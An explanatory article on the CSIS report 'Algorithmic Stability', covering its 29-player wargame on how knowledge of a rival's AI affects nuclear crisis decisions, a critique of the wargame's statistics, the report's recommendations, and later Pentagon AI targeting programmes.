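# The CSIS report "Algorithmic Stability: How AI Could Shape the Future of Deterrence"

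## What the report is and which theories it tests

*Algorithmic Stability: How AI Could Shape the Future of Deterrence* is a report on how artificial intelligence could change the way nuclear powers handle a crisis. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published it on 10 June 2024 in its On Future War series. Benjamin Jensen, who works in the think tank's Futures Lab and teaches strategic studies at the Marine Corps University, wrote it with two of the lab's researchers, Yasir Atalan and Jose M. Macias III. The money came from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that deals with weapons of mass destruction, and from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a private foundation.

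"Algorithmic Stability: How AI Could Shape the Future of Deterrence" considers what the Cuban Missile Crisis would look like if software sped up the decisions. In October 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers had nearly two weeks to argue over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A future president might have software that sorts the satellite images, predicts the rival's next move and ranks the options within minutes, and the rival might have it too. The report uses AI/ML, short for artificial intelligence and machine learning, to mean any such software in a state's military, intelligence agencies or foreign policy bodies. To test whether leaders' knowledge of a rival's AI/ML matters, the authors ran a wargame in which 29 national security professionals faced an invented country.

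Another Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security, published a report on AI and nuclear weapons in February 2025, *Averting AI Armageddon*, by Jacob Stokes, Colin Kahl, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Nicholas Lokker. *Averting AI Armageddon* analyses the rivalry between the United States, China and Russia. It argues that the danger of any particular use of AI depends on the role that humans keep, how far the system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attack or defence.

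### Deterrence and how it fails

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by making the expected cost of acting exceed the gain. Suppose the rival wants an island worth G to it, and sees a probability p of retaliation costing C. It should not try to take the island if p × C is larger than G. Both p and C are the rival's estimates, which is why so much of the theory concerns perception. Erica Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, takes further conditions from Thomas Schelling, the economist whose Cold War books still frame the subject. The rival has to understand the threat, believe it, and believe that it will escape punishment if it holds back, since a state that expects to be attacked whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

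Between nuclear powers, the threat depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. Missile submarines are the usual example, because an enemy can't destroy them in advance without finding them. When both sides have such forces, neither has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis, a condition called crisis stability. Several of the sources below use "strategic stability" for a slightly wider version of the same idea. If both sides instead had only bombers parked on open airfields, each would have a reason to strike before it lost them. Strategists call this pressure "use it or lose it".

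A crisis can also escalate when nobody wants a nuclear war. James Johnson's *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021) examines inadvertent escalation, in which a state deliberately does something it considers unremarkable but its rival sees as crossing a line. For example, one air force might bomb a radar to protect its pilots. If the other side also relied on that radar for warning of nuclear missiles, it might conclude that a nuclear attack is on its way. Accidental escalation differs because nobody chose the act that starts it, as when a technical fault causes a launch.

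Johnson builds on the political scientist Barry Posen, who traced inadvertent escalation to offensive military doctrine, the confusion of war and the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival feel less safe. A government that sends more surveillance aircraft towards a border may only want early warning, but its neighbour thinks it is choosing targets. The dilemma is worst when outsiders cannot tell defensive equipment from offensive equipment, which is usually the case with software.

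The last term, "battle network", means the linked sensors, communications, data processing, decision-makers and weapons that a military uses to find and strike targets. For example, a satellite photographs a ship, a data link carries the image to a computer that identifies the ship, an officer approves an attack, and an aircraft fires a missile. A military can use AI at every step, mostly where rivals cannot see it.

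### Why AI might make crises worse

By 2024 a sizeable literature held that AI would destabilize relations between nuclear powers, and its most familiar theme was speed. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) starts with conventional war, where militaries have the most to gain from automation. If one side's autonomous systems react faster than human crews and staffs can, the other side begins to fear that it will lose its conventional forces, or even its nuclear ones, before its leaders have time to meet. It can put its nuclear forces on higher alert, hand launch authority to commanders in the field, automate part of the launch process, or adopt a plan to strike first. These measures are defensive, but they leave fewer steps between a mistake and a nuclear explosion.

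The extreme case is the "flash war", a name that recalls the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania, the Dow Jones index fell by more than 9 per cent in five minutes that day, and trading algorithms made the fall worse. On this view, keeping a human in the loop may only delay a similar military spiral unless all sides have some way to halt it. The comparison seems to me to understate the problem, because an exchange can suspend trading for everybody, but two armies in a crisis have no equivalent body that can stop them both.

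Speed also makes signals harder to read. Leaders in a crisis try to show resolve without seeming to attack, and the rival has to notice the difference. Johnson expects AI to add to the confusion by shortening the time for interpretation, flooding decision-makers with information and giving outsiders better tools for faking it. He points to the 2019 crisis that followed a terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir, when doctored images and false reports on social media fed calls for retaliation against Pakistan. Software is also a poor signal in itself. Horowitz and colleagues use the game of chicken to explain why. A driver in that game wins by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. A state that automates its retaliation makes a similar commitment but has no way to prove it to others.

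Then there is the quality of the advice. AI systems are often brittle, which means that they work well in familiar conditions and fail in new ones, and opaque, which means that their users cannot see how they reached a result. Nuclear attack is about as unfamiliar as conditions get, because nobody has a dataset of real ones to train on. Horowitz and colleagues draw their best evidence from older and simpler machines:

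- In 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system showed five American missiles on their way, at its highest level of confidence. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, put the odds of a real attack at about even and reported a malfunction. He was right.
- The KGB's VRYAN program tracked the balance of forces to tell Soviet leaders when they would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to feed it reports that fitted their leaders' fears, and the leaders then read its output as confirmation.
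- In 2003 American crews operating Patriot air defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. Humans had the final say on firing, and they trusted the machine.

The Patriot crews showed automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine even when the evidence contradicts it. These cases show that people misuse automated warnings, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens. None of the three systems used modern machine learning.

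The remaining fear concerns the balance of power. Steve Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, warn that new technologies could together allow constant tracking of submarines, mobile missile launchers and bombers, the forces that make a second strike possible. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that such tracking would work at sea. An attacker would have to detect, identify, follow and hit every missile submarine at nearly the same time, using small drones that have limited range and communicate badly under water. A single surviving missile could destroy a city. But they add that a state may act on a false belief that it is vulnerable just as it would on a true one. Johnson finds some sign of such beliefs in China, whose analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, much as the Soviets worried about a missile gap.

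### The answer from bargaining theory

"Algorithmic Stability" argues that nobody had tested this literature's claims, which rested on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and wargames that could illustrate a danger but not measure it. It also argues that writers on inadvertent escalation often overlook how better information helps calm a crisis.

That second objection comes from the bargaining theory of war, which the political scientist James Fearon put into its standard form in 1995. War brings losses to both sides, so two states that agree on how a war would go should prefer a settlement that reflects the likely result and avoids those losses. For example, two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each, war would bring each of them losses of 10, and the stronger would win with probability 0.6. Fighting is then worth 50 to the stronger state (0.6 × 100 − 10) and 30 to the weaker (0.4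 × 100 − 10). Any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than war.

If the weaker state instead believes, wrongly, that it would win with probability 0.7, it expects 60 from fighting and will accept nothing less in a negotiation. That leaves 40 for a rival who can get 50 by force, so missing information has eliminated every deal both sides would accept. If algorithms spread across a battle network give each side a truer picture of the other's strength and resolve, they should make such deals possible again. "Algorithmic Stability" predicts that the fog of war will remain but that forecasts of it will improve.

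The argument is sound as far as it goes, but bargaining theory identifies a second cause of war that better information does not remove. Suppose the same two states both know the odds exactly, and a new AI system will raise the stronger state's chance of winning to 0.9 within a year. The weaker state can get 30 by fighting today. Next year its rival will concede at most 20, and cannot easily promise more. Fighting now starts to look sensible, and clearer intelligence about the rival's program only shows the weaker state more precisely how long it has to act. "Algorithmic Stability" itself says that a state with more information is likelier to spot windows of opportunity, which is reassuring for that state but not for its rival.

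Their complaint about neglect also applies to some writers more than others. Johnson discusses how AI could reduce false alarms, help states understand a rival's actions and help verify arms control agreements. Horowitz and colleagues think automated analysis could reassure leaders that no attack is coming. The complaint about testing is stronger, and it shaped the experiment. If AI sets off a security dilemma, players should choose harsher measures. If missing information is the problem, players who know a rival's AI/ML capabilities should behave differently from players who have to guess.

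### Confidence, experience and the many kinds of AI

Later theoretical work has moved away from a single conclusion. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, returns to the subject after two years as a Pentagon official and finds logical arguments on both sides but too little evidence to choose between them. He proposes that both may be right at different times. When a technology is new, people expect too much of it and automation bias is strongest. After some failures, they trust it less than it deserves, a period he calls the trust gap. With experience, their expectations come to match its performance.

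The first period is the most dangerous, because a military might hand early warning to an algorithm that is not ready. The second is also risky, because officers who distrust a good system may ignore it when it correctly identifies a false alarm. Horowitz offers the sequence as a conceptual model and admits that some technologies skip the hype.

Horowitz argues that how a state uses AI depends mainly on its confidence in its second-strike forces. A government sure that its submarines would survive an attack gains little from automating a launch decision and has a great deal to lose. One that fears a disarming attack may accept the risk, and he names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might be tempted. The Soviet Union set a precedent with Perimeter, a semi-automatic "dead hand" system meant to ensure retaliation if a first strike killed the leadership. Accounts differ on how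 it worked and whether it ever became fully operational. Former Soviet officers told interviewers that it was meant to calm their own leaders, who would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning if they knew retaliation was certain. Such a system could therefore reduce the risk of a hasty decision while increasing the risk of an accident.

Treating confidence as the deciding factor is difficult because AI may itself change it. Horowitz means the confidence a state has before AI is introduced. If better surveillance then reduces that confidence, a secure state can become insecure and start taking the risks he associates with insecurity. He allows for this, noting that the threat to second-strike forces would be more serious if AI and related technologies progressed faster than most experts assume.

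Lonergan goes further and doubts that the general question has an answer, because there is no single "deterrence" and no single "military AI". Software that sorts intelligence reports, a drone that steers itself and a program that hunts for flaws in computer networks raise separate problems. Even a single property can have opposing effects. A fast, autonomous response makes a threat of punishment more believable, but it also weakens the assurance that restraint will keep the rival safe, because the rival cannot be sure that anyone could call it off.

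Provided that the algorithms are reliable and the data reasonably free of bias, she agrees with the CSIS report that better inferences about what a rival can do and intends to do should help deterrence. But she also cites Edward Geist, who reaches a hopeful conclusion from the opposite premise. Geist expects AI to improve military deception, acting as a "fog of war machine" that keeps nuclear forces hidden and makes a disarming strike too uncertain to attempt. The two positions are compatible if they concern different kinds of information. A crisis becomes more stable when a state learns that its rival does not intend to attack, but it may become less stable if the state learns where all of its rival's submarines are.

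## How the wargames worked and what the players chose

Jensen, Atalan and Macias built a crisis scenario as a tabletop exercise, a wargame in which players read a briefing, discuss it and decide what their country should do. This let them vary what players knew about a rival's AI and keep everything else the same. CSIS ran two of these exercises in early 2023, and all 29 players had at least ten years' experience in national security.

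Many wargames are designed to train their players. *Forging Wargamers*, by Brandon Valeriano and Jensen, argues for also using them as experiments. (Valeriano is a political scientist who worked with Jensen at the Marine Corps University.) Wars are rare, and researchers can't start one to see how leaders respond, so those who want a comparison group have to simulate a war.

### An invented crisis and a scripted rival

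The players played Green State, which has a treaty with Orange State, a small country in a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both have nuclear weapons and second-strike capability. Green's standing policy is to deter Purple from acting against Green's allies while limiting the risk of a wider war, and these two aims conflict once fighting starts. The designers wanted a crisis that would be hard to contain, so they included a long rivalry, a territorial dispute and an alliance, all of which research on past wars links to escalation.

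The designers invented the countries so that players would not simply act out their views of the United States and China. *Wargames as Data* (2023) describes the same choice in the International Crisis War Game, a study of cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, and explains that players tend to caricature a setting that resembles the real world. Invented countries make the game less realistic, and an official who has spent ten years studying Beijing can use little of that knowledge on Purple State.

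Purple's moves followed a script, but the players did not know this. Wargamers call this a 1.5-sided game. Purple escalated in every round whatever Green did, so every player faced the same provocations and the researchers could compare their responses. Because no choice could calm Purple or provoke it further, the experiment shows what players chose, but not whether their choices would have made a war more likely.

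The researchers randomly assigned players to two groups in separate rooms, each with a facilitator. Both groups received the same account of the crisis, the military balance and Green's policy, and only the intelligence estimate differed. The known-AI group learned how Purple's AI/ML capabilities compared with Green's, while the unknown-AI group learned that this was unknown. CSIS describes the capabilities in the first case as "known and balanced", so these players also learned that their rival was not ahead. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from that reassurance rather than from the knowledge itself. A third group, told that Purple had a clear lead, would have separated the two explanations.

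### The cyber game behind it

CSIS adapted the design from Corcyra, an earlier tabletop exercise about cyber escalation. Valeriano and Jensen's *De-escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* (2022) appears to describe the same game. Small teams read briefing papers about a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Green and Purple, and each participant picked three responses from a menu. Of the 400 participants, 213 were students, 100 were military officers or other service members, and 40 worked on foreign policy in government.

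That experiment varied whether participants could respond with cyber operations and whether the rival seemed to have used them in the crisis. Only 20 of the 400 participants said at the outset that they wanted to escalate. Participants who had cyber options tended to respond more mildly. When the rival seemed to have used cyber operations, 48 out of 100 participants without cyber options put together a response package of above-average severity, compared with 29 out of 100 who had them.

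Jensen and Valeriano also presented the crisis to about 3,000 members of the public in the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation* (2019). Escalation was again the least popular answer, chosen by 10 per cent of Americans, 16 per cent of Russians and 5.5 per cent of Israelis. People facing this crisis for the first time mostly try to contain it, with or without new technology, so restraint in the opening round of the AI game is weak evidence that AI is harmless.

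In the cyber game, the version of the scenario affected how severely participants responded, but it made no significant difference to how they divided their choices among diplomacy, information, military force and economic pressure. Most people spread their choices widely in every version, and 333 of the 400 used three different instruments. Since a change in technology that altered severity had no significant effect on the mix of instruments among 400 people, that measure is unlikely to show much in a game with 29.

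### Three rounds

The AI game began with a tense standoff but no fighting. Each player picked three flexible deterrent options, which are prepared steps meant to calm or deter a rival before fighting starts. The menu had 24 options, six for each of the four instruments of power, graded from 1 (mildest) to 6 (most severe). On a similar menu in the Atlantic Council survey, the mild options included calling publicly for talks and pulling forces back while collecting more intelligence. The middle options included sanctions on individuals and shows of force, and the most severe included a full economic embargo and limited military strikes.

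In the second round, Purple fired 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange. Orange intercepted half of them. The rest damaged a frigate, downed two patrol aircraft and destroyed an ammunition depot. Up to 20 Orange personnel died, according to early reports. Four Green military advisers also died. Satellite navigation failed in places, and hackers broke into networks in Orange and Green. Purple called the attack limited and threatened a broader one if Orange or Green responded.

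Players now had to choose a flexible response option (a prepared military reply to an attack) and the layer of Purple's battle network it should affect. The five layers were sensing, communicating, processing, decision and effectors (weapons).

By the third round Purple was attacking across the whole theatre, still with conventional weapons. It tried to kill Orange's leaders, destroyed more than 30 per cent of Orange's combat power and knocked out half of its critical civilian infrastructure. It also hit Green directly, striking targets that included early-warning radars, intelligence satellites, the airfields that held most of Green's bombers and the ports that supported its submarines. Writers on inadvertent escalation worry about this kind of attack. Green had lost a tenth of its air and naval forces. Purple warned that further strikes by Green might force it to widen the war, possibly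 with nuclear weapons.

Players also rated the risk that their response would lead to nuclear escalation, using this scale:

1. No risk.
2. A limited conventional clash.
3. Conventional strikes on nuclear forces and their support systems.
4. A limited nuclear attack.
5. A large nuclear attack on nuclear forces.
6. A large nuclear attack on civilians.

The scale records what kind of retaliation a player expected but not how likely the player thought it was, which matters a great deal in a nuclear crisis. A player who expected a conventional reply but also saw a 5 per cent chance of losing several cities had no obvious number to pick.

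### Mostly the same choices

On most measures the two groups did not differ significantly, meaning that chance could easily have produced the gaps between them.

| What players chose | Known-AI group | Unknown-AI group | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments of power, round 1 | A mix | A mix | No |
| Average severity, round 1 | Similar | Similar | No |
| Layer to attack, rounds 2 and 3 | Leaned towards decision-making | Leaned towards weapons | No |
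| Expected retaliation, round 2 | Limited conventional clash | Limited conventional clash | No |
| Expected retaliation, round 3 | Conventional strikes on nuclear forces | Conventional strikes on nuclear forces | No |
| Military response, round 3 | Limited strikes | Stronger conventional strikes | Yes |

The web version of the report gives no test statistics for these comparisons, so readers cannot tell whether a difference narrowly missed statistical significance or there was no difference. This matters because, with so few players, only a large difference would have been significant.

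CSIS reads the first two results as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. It also finds a difference in style that the average severity does not show. The known-AI group made 10 choices at the lowest level, mostly diplomacy and intelligence work, while the unknown-AI group made 4. At level 3, the known-AI group made 14 choices (36 per cent) and the unknown-AI group made 23 (60 per cent). Players who knew about Purple's AI expected its battle network to pick up a faint signal. Those who did not know used firmer moves to test Purple's capabilities and resolve.

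The evidence for this pattern is weak. The percentages imply about 39 choices in one group and 38 in the other, or 77 in all, but 29 players with three choices each should have made 87. The web text does not explain the gap. Taken alone, the level 3 difference is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. But each player contributed up to three choices, so the choices may not be independent, and with six levels to compare, there is a fair chance that one would stand out by luck.

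This also doesn't show that the known-AI group was milder overall. If the two groups had the same average, the known-AI group must have balanced its mild choices with some at level 4 or above. Its members may have disagreed more with each other than the other group's members did.

### Why extra surveillance seemed worth the risk

In both groups, the first discussion was mainly about people. The known-AI group disagreed about whether Purple was hostile but accepted that it was objecting to Green's conduct in the region. They wanted a way out that wouldn't make them look weak. Some favoured a public call for calm, while others preferred to warn Purple's elite privately through third parties. Players discussed AI mainly as a way to understand the situation better.

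Most of them also wanted more surveillance aircraft and other sensors in the region, for early warning and to protect Green's communications. They saw a danger that Purple's automated warning systems might be unable to distinguish a show of resolve from preparation for an attack. They thought direct contact between the two governments would reduce this danger, and that most algorithms would weigh probabilities before predicting war.

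CSIS argues that because countries often step up surveillance but seldom go to war, a program trained on past cases should treat extra surveillance as routine. For example, if one crisis in a hundred ends in an attack, and surveillance increases before 90 per cent of attacks but also in 30 per cent of crises that end without one, seeing an increase raises the probability of attack from 1 per cent to only about 3 per cent.

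The arithmetic is right, but the threshold for raising an alarm depends on how a government weighs missed attacks against false alarms. A government that considers a missed attack a hundred times worse should want a warning at a probability of about 1 per cent, so 3 per cent is enough. The rarity of attacks also did not prevent the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

The unknown-AI group reached much the same answer but was more anxious. They put more weight on diplomacy because they hoped to learn directly what intelligence had not told them, and they believed both sides would be safer if each understood the other's AI. They wanted surveillance partly to find out whether Purple was using AI that might misread their actions. Some worried that Purple would notice the new sensors and send its own forces to avoid appearing to have fallen behind, but on balance the group thought being unable to see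 Purple's next move was worse. To appear less threatening, they proposed outside mediation and moving some ships and aircraft away from Purple.

CSIS treats this search for a way out as evidence against the idea that AI sets off a security dilemma. The evidence only partly supports that conclusion. Uncertainty about AI did not push these players towards harsher measures in the first round, but a security dilemma also requires a rival who feels threatened and responds, and Purple was following a script. The players' worry about the sensors also matches the dilemma fairly well, and they still decided to send the sensors.

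### Decision systems or weapons

After the missiles landed, the groups began to reason differently about targets, though the difference in their choices was not significant. The known-AI group was drawn to the decision layer, the systems that helped Purple's leaders choose a response. Its players reasoned that if Green disrupted these systems, it might slow the crisis, give humans time to think and make it harder for Purple to retaliate at machine speed. They suggested ways to confuse or deceive the systems instead of destroying them.

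They were more wary of attacking the processing layer, the large data centres where a military turns raw information into something usable. Data centres often stand beside power and telecommunications facilities that civilians depend on. An attack could kill civilians and look like the start of counter-value targeting, striking a country's cities and economy instead of its forces. The report is inconsistent here, since it also lists processing among the layers this group preferred to attack. Perhaps the group's choices didn't match its discussion.

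Attacking an opponent's decision layer to slow it down can be dangerous if the opponent can't tell that this is the purpose. A government whose command systems fail in the middle of a war may conclude that an enemy is trying to cut off its leaders before a nuclear strike. CSIS warns in its findings that a state that blinds its rival could set off an automated "dead hand" response.

The unknown-AI group preferred to strike weapons because they could not judge what an attack on Purple's software would accomplish, but knew that a destroyed missile launcher could not fire back. They debated cyber operations but chose physical strikes, which they could carry out quickly, limit to a few proportionate targets and make visible to the rest of the world. Players in the earlier game had paired cyber options with milder choices, but they were reacting to the start of a crisis. The players in this game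 were reacting to an attack that had killed four of their country's advisers, and they wanted Purple to see their response.

Some of them also warned against attacking communications, which would make a poor system worse just as Purple's leaders came to depend on it. An algorithm cut off from new information may keep giving advice based on outdated information, so the leaders could receive confident recommendations about a situation that no longer existed.

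### Escalating to de-escalate

By the third round, all the players in both groups believed that Green and Purple were at war, that Purple was hostile, and that further escalation was imminent. On average, both groups expected their own response to lead to conventional strikes on Green's nuclear forces and supporting systems. Purple had just made strikes of this kind, bombing radars and bomber bases. In discussion, the known-AI group worried more about a limited nuclear attack.

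It also retaliated with less force, choosing limited strikes on Purple's military. Its players spoke of signaling to both Purple's leaders and their algorithms that a way out remained. The unknown-AI group chose a heavier conventional attack, arguing that Green should "escalate to de-escalate" by striking hard enough to convince Purple that continuing would be too damaging. CSIS interprets this as the players using superior force to make up for not knowing how Purple's AI fed into its decisions.

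This is the experiment's only statistically significant difference, and it fits the claim that missing information makes conflict worse. Fear may also explain part of it, since the players who knew about Purple's AI were more worried about nuclear weapons. That worry could have restrained them as much as any confidence in their intelligence. CSIS also sees a possible new route to inadvertent escalation, in which a state strikes partly to find out what its rival can do.

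Jensen and Valeriano had been more critical of the same logic in the Atlantic Council survey, where they called escalating to de-escalate "a dangerous opening move". By round three, the players were past the opening move, and a weak reply to an attack on that scale also carried risks. Still, the unknown-AI group chose its heavier strikes immediately after Purple had warned that more strikes might lead it to use nuclear weapons. The game ended there, so the players never learned whether Purple would have acted on its warning.

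## What 29 players can show, and what the report recommends

CSIS found no significant difference between its two groups on most measures. The exception was in the last round, when the unknown-AI group chose heavier strikes. How much we can trust either result depends first on the number of players.

### How large a difference the games could detect

The statistical power of an experiment is the probability that it will detect a real difference. Dividing 29 people in two gives groups of about 14 and 15. If σ is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one player and the average, the uncertainty in the gap between the two groups' averages (its standard error) is σ√(1/14 + 1/15), or 0.37σ. For an 80 per cent chance of passing the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, the true gap has to be nearly three times that, or slightly more than one standard deviation.

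Suppose the severity of players' choices typically varied by one level on the six-level menu. If the known-AI group averaged 2.5, the unknown-AI group would have had to average about 3.6 for the experiment to detect the difference reliably. Smaller effects would usually have escaped it:

| True difference, in standard deviations | Chance of detecting it with 29 players | Players needed for an 80 per cent chance |
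|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8% | About 790 |
| 0.5 | 25% | About 130 |
| 0.8 | 55% | About 50 |
| 1.1 | 81% | About 30 |

On a yes-or-no choice, the groups would have to differ by about 50 percentage points, such as 25 per cent against 75. Even if half of each group had said yes, the true difference could plausibly be up to 36 points in either direction.

A null result from this experiment is therefore weak evidence that there was no effect. CSIS accurately reports "no observable effect on strategy", because the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. But it also concludes that AI will not fundamentally change strategy and that "AI/ML does not pose risks on its own", which is much more than the data can support. It also describes AI as equally likely to stabilize or destabilize a crisis, although neither probability could be estimated from the games.

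These calculations also assume that the players decided independently, but they discussed the crisis in shared rooms. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of players by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of people in a room and r measures how alike their answers are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' answers) to 1 (identical). With 14 people in a room and an r of only 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 13 × 0.1 = 2.3, so the 29 players provide as much information as 29 ÷ 2.3, or about 13, independent players. If discussion made their answers more alike and r was 0.3, they provide only as much as about six.

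The correction cannot separate the effect of the intelligence estimate from the effect of the room, because each room had its own facilitator and its own most persuasive player. If one former commander talked the others into "escalating to de-escalate", the results would look the same as if the players had chosen it because they lacked information about Purple's AI.

### The results that stood out

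CSIS emphasizes the first-round choices at level 3, where the known-AI group made 14 of about 39 choices and the unknown-AI group made 23 of about 38. If all 77 choices were independent, a standard chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.03, so a gap at least this large would occur 3 per cent of the time if the groups did not really differ. A stricter version of the test for small samples gives 0.05.

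The totals are uncertain. About ten choices are missing, and there is no total for which 23 choices would round to 60 per cent (23 out of 38 is 61 per cent and 23 out of 39 is 59). If the missing choices were all at other levels, the p-value would be between 0.03 and 0.09, depending on which group had the extra player.

The design effect also applies to choices made by the same player. With three choices from each (m = 3) and r = 0.2, it is 1.4, which raises the p-value from 0.03 to about 0.07. Players who deliberately mixed mild and firm options would lower the p-value, but discussion in the room would raise it further.

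None of the theories under test predicted a gap at level 3 in particular. The simplest correction for choosing that level from the six afterwards multiplies the p-value by six, which gives 0.18. At level 1, where the known-AI group made 10 choices and the unknown-AI group made 4, the p-value is about 0.09 before any correction.

The third-round difference in military response is more plausible, because bargaining theory predicts that missing information makes conflict worse. But it was the only significant result among about six main comparisons. If AI made no difference and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 per cent. The tests all involved the same people, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower. To keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5 per cent, the p-value for any one comparison would have to be below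 about 0.008. The web version of the report does not give the p-value for this result.

Even if the effect is real, it is probably smaller than the experiment measured. With groups this small, a measured difference in averages must be about three-quarters of a standard deviation to be statistically significant. A true effect of half a standard deviation would reach significance only if the experiment measured it as at least one and a half times its real size.

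### A rival with AI in both rooms

A larger version of the same experiment would still not answer the main question of how AI itself affects deterrence, because both groups faced a rival that had AI. The unknown-AI group knew that Purple had AI systems but not how good they were or how Purple used them. Comparing the two groups therefore tests the effect of information about a rival's AI. Measuring the effect of AI itself would require a group whose rival had none.

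None of the players used AI either. They never had to decide whether to believe a machine's confident recommendation, so the games could not reveal automation bias. Because Purple followed a script, the games also could not produce a spiral in which each side's software reacts to the other's. The experiment therefore did not test the most worrying arguments in the literature, which are about these situations.

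CSIS acknowledges several of the limits. It calls for more observations, more players from outside the United States, and further conditions such as "no AI/ML capability". It also notes that experts "tend to get things wrong and may not see change", and suggests comparing them with the public.

"Algorithmic Stability" also warns that age, gender or type of experience may have skewed the results. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, but not reliably with only 29 people. If ten of the players had been military officers, for example, chance alone would have put at least seven of them in the same group about a quarter of the time.

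### What small games are good for

Games with a few experts are better at revealing how people reason than at showing how common that reasoning is, which takes many more players. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that when a game is played only once or twice, much of its value lies in how players reach their decisions. The CSIS players raised several ideas that a survey might have missed, such as the worry that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms advising on outdated information. One experienced official who reasons this way is enough to show that the danger deserves study.

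Peter Rautenbach (2025) wants to keep this richness and add numbers. In *Play to prevent*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, he recalls Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game shocked its participants and helped turn Washington away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. A single game can evidently change minds, whether or not its outcome was typical.

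Rautenbach proposes simplifying the rules so that researchers can run dozens or even hundreds more playthroughs and vary one thing at a time, such as whether players have AI decision support. That would fill the largest gap in the CSIS design. He also gives a reason to doubt that human control is enough. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers have said that operators sometimes spent 20 seconds checking a target proposed by the Lavender system in Gaza, and confirmed only that the target was male. Their account remains largely unverified, as he notes, but so brief a check would be a weak safeguard, and CSIS relies heavily on the assumption that there will "almost certainly be a human in the loop".

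The scale he has in mind is feasible, since Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer drew on a wargame with 580 players for *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. Smaller rooms would also reduce the number of players needed. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 130 independent players. With r at 0.1, the design effect raises that to about 300 in rooms of 14, but only about 180 in rooms of five.

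### More experiments, and then a war

The report makes three recommendations. The first is that the national security community stop worrying about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and start building software that helps officials cope with too much information. CSIS also wants more trials like the Pentagon's GIDE series, which connects military headquarters and tests data tools on crises and the early stages of conflict. (GIDE officially stands for Global Information Dominance Experiments, though the report gives the last word as "Exercise".) It wants these trials to include allies and civilian departments, starting with how the State Department and the Treasury choose among flexible deterrent options.

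The games support involving civilian departments. No player in the first round relied on a single instrument of power, so software built only around military options would leave out much of what leaders do in a crisis. The games don't provide comparable support for the advice to start building software, because no player tried any.

GIDE is also an experiment in a looser sense than the CSIS games. Its teams try out tools on live data, keep what works and improve it at the next event. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted twelve events, held about every three months. After adopting tools from one of them, US Central Command reported a tenfold increase in the number of targets it could identify and act on within 24 hours. That increase is useful in a war, but it is weak evidence that commanders would judge a crisis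 better, and writers on flash wars fear faster targeting. GAO also found that the organizations running such experiments did not share their lessons widely, so others risked solving the same problems again.

Allies have since become regular participants. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs GIDE. Its page *CJADC2*, named after the Pentagon's plan for connecting its forces and those of its allies, lists teams from every service branch, all eleven combatant commands and foreign partners, but does not mention the State Department or the Treasury. A separate army-led exercise in spring 2025 involved more than 6,000 personnel from six countries, according to The Watch's *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026).

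The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. In May, Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, and a related data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in a matter of weeks. He said they had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Stanley runs the office responsible for the systems, and his statement gives no error rate or count of civilian deaths. But it does show that the Pentagon did not wait for the kind of research CSIS recommended before adopting them.

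A newer project called Agent Network uses AI agents to scan intelligence and offer commanders options within seconds. The Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) promises in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the agents will not select or strike targets themselves. Commanders will make every decision, a position the CSIS players were never in.

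### How to fight a network

The second recommendation is campaign analysis, the study of how a series of battles and operations might unfold. CSIS wants the Pentagon to combine military history, wargames and modelling to learn how a state can protect its own battle network and degrade its rival's without setting off a wider war. CSIS also asks whether existing procedures for planning and choosing targets still suit this kind of conflict.

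This recommendation rests on the players' discussions in the second and third rounds, because their choices of which layer to attack did not differ significantly. Experienced people disagreed about whether to attack decision systems or weapons, which is a fair reason to study the question but does not show which answer is right.

Some relevant work has followed. Vance (2026) reports in *Space Force Advances Battle Management Concepts Through Chalkydri IV Wargame* that the US Space Force finished a wargame on managing battles in space in July 2026, with participants from other services. Stanley describes Ender's Foundry, a simulation project for developing new tactics and improving how humans and machines work together. Both efforts aim to improve how forces fight, while CSIS also wanted analysts to weigh military advantage against the risk of escalation.

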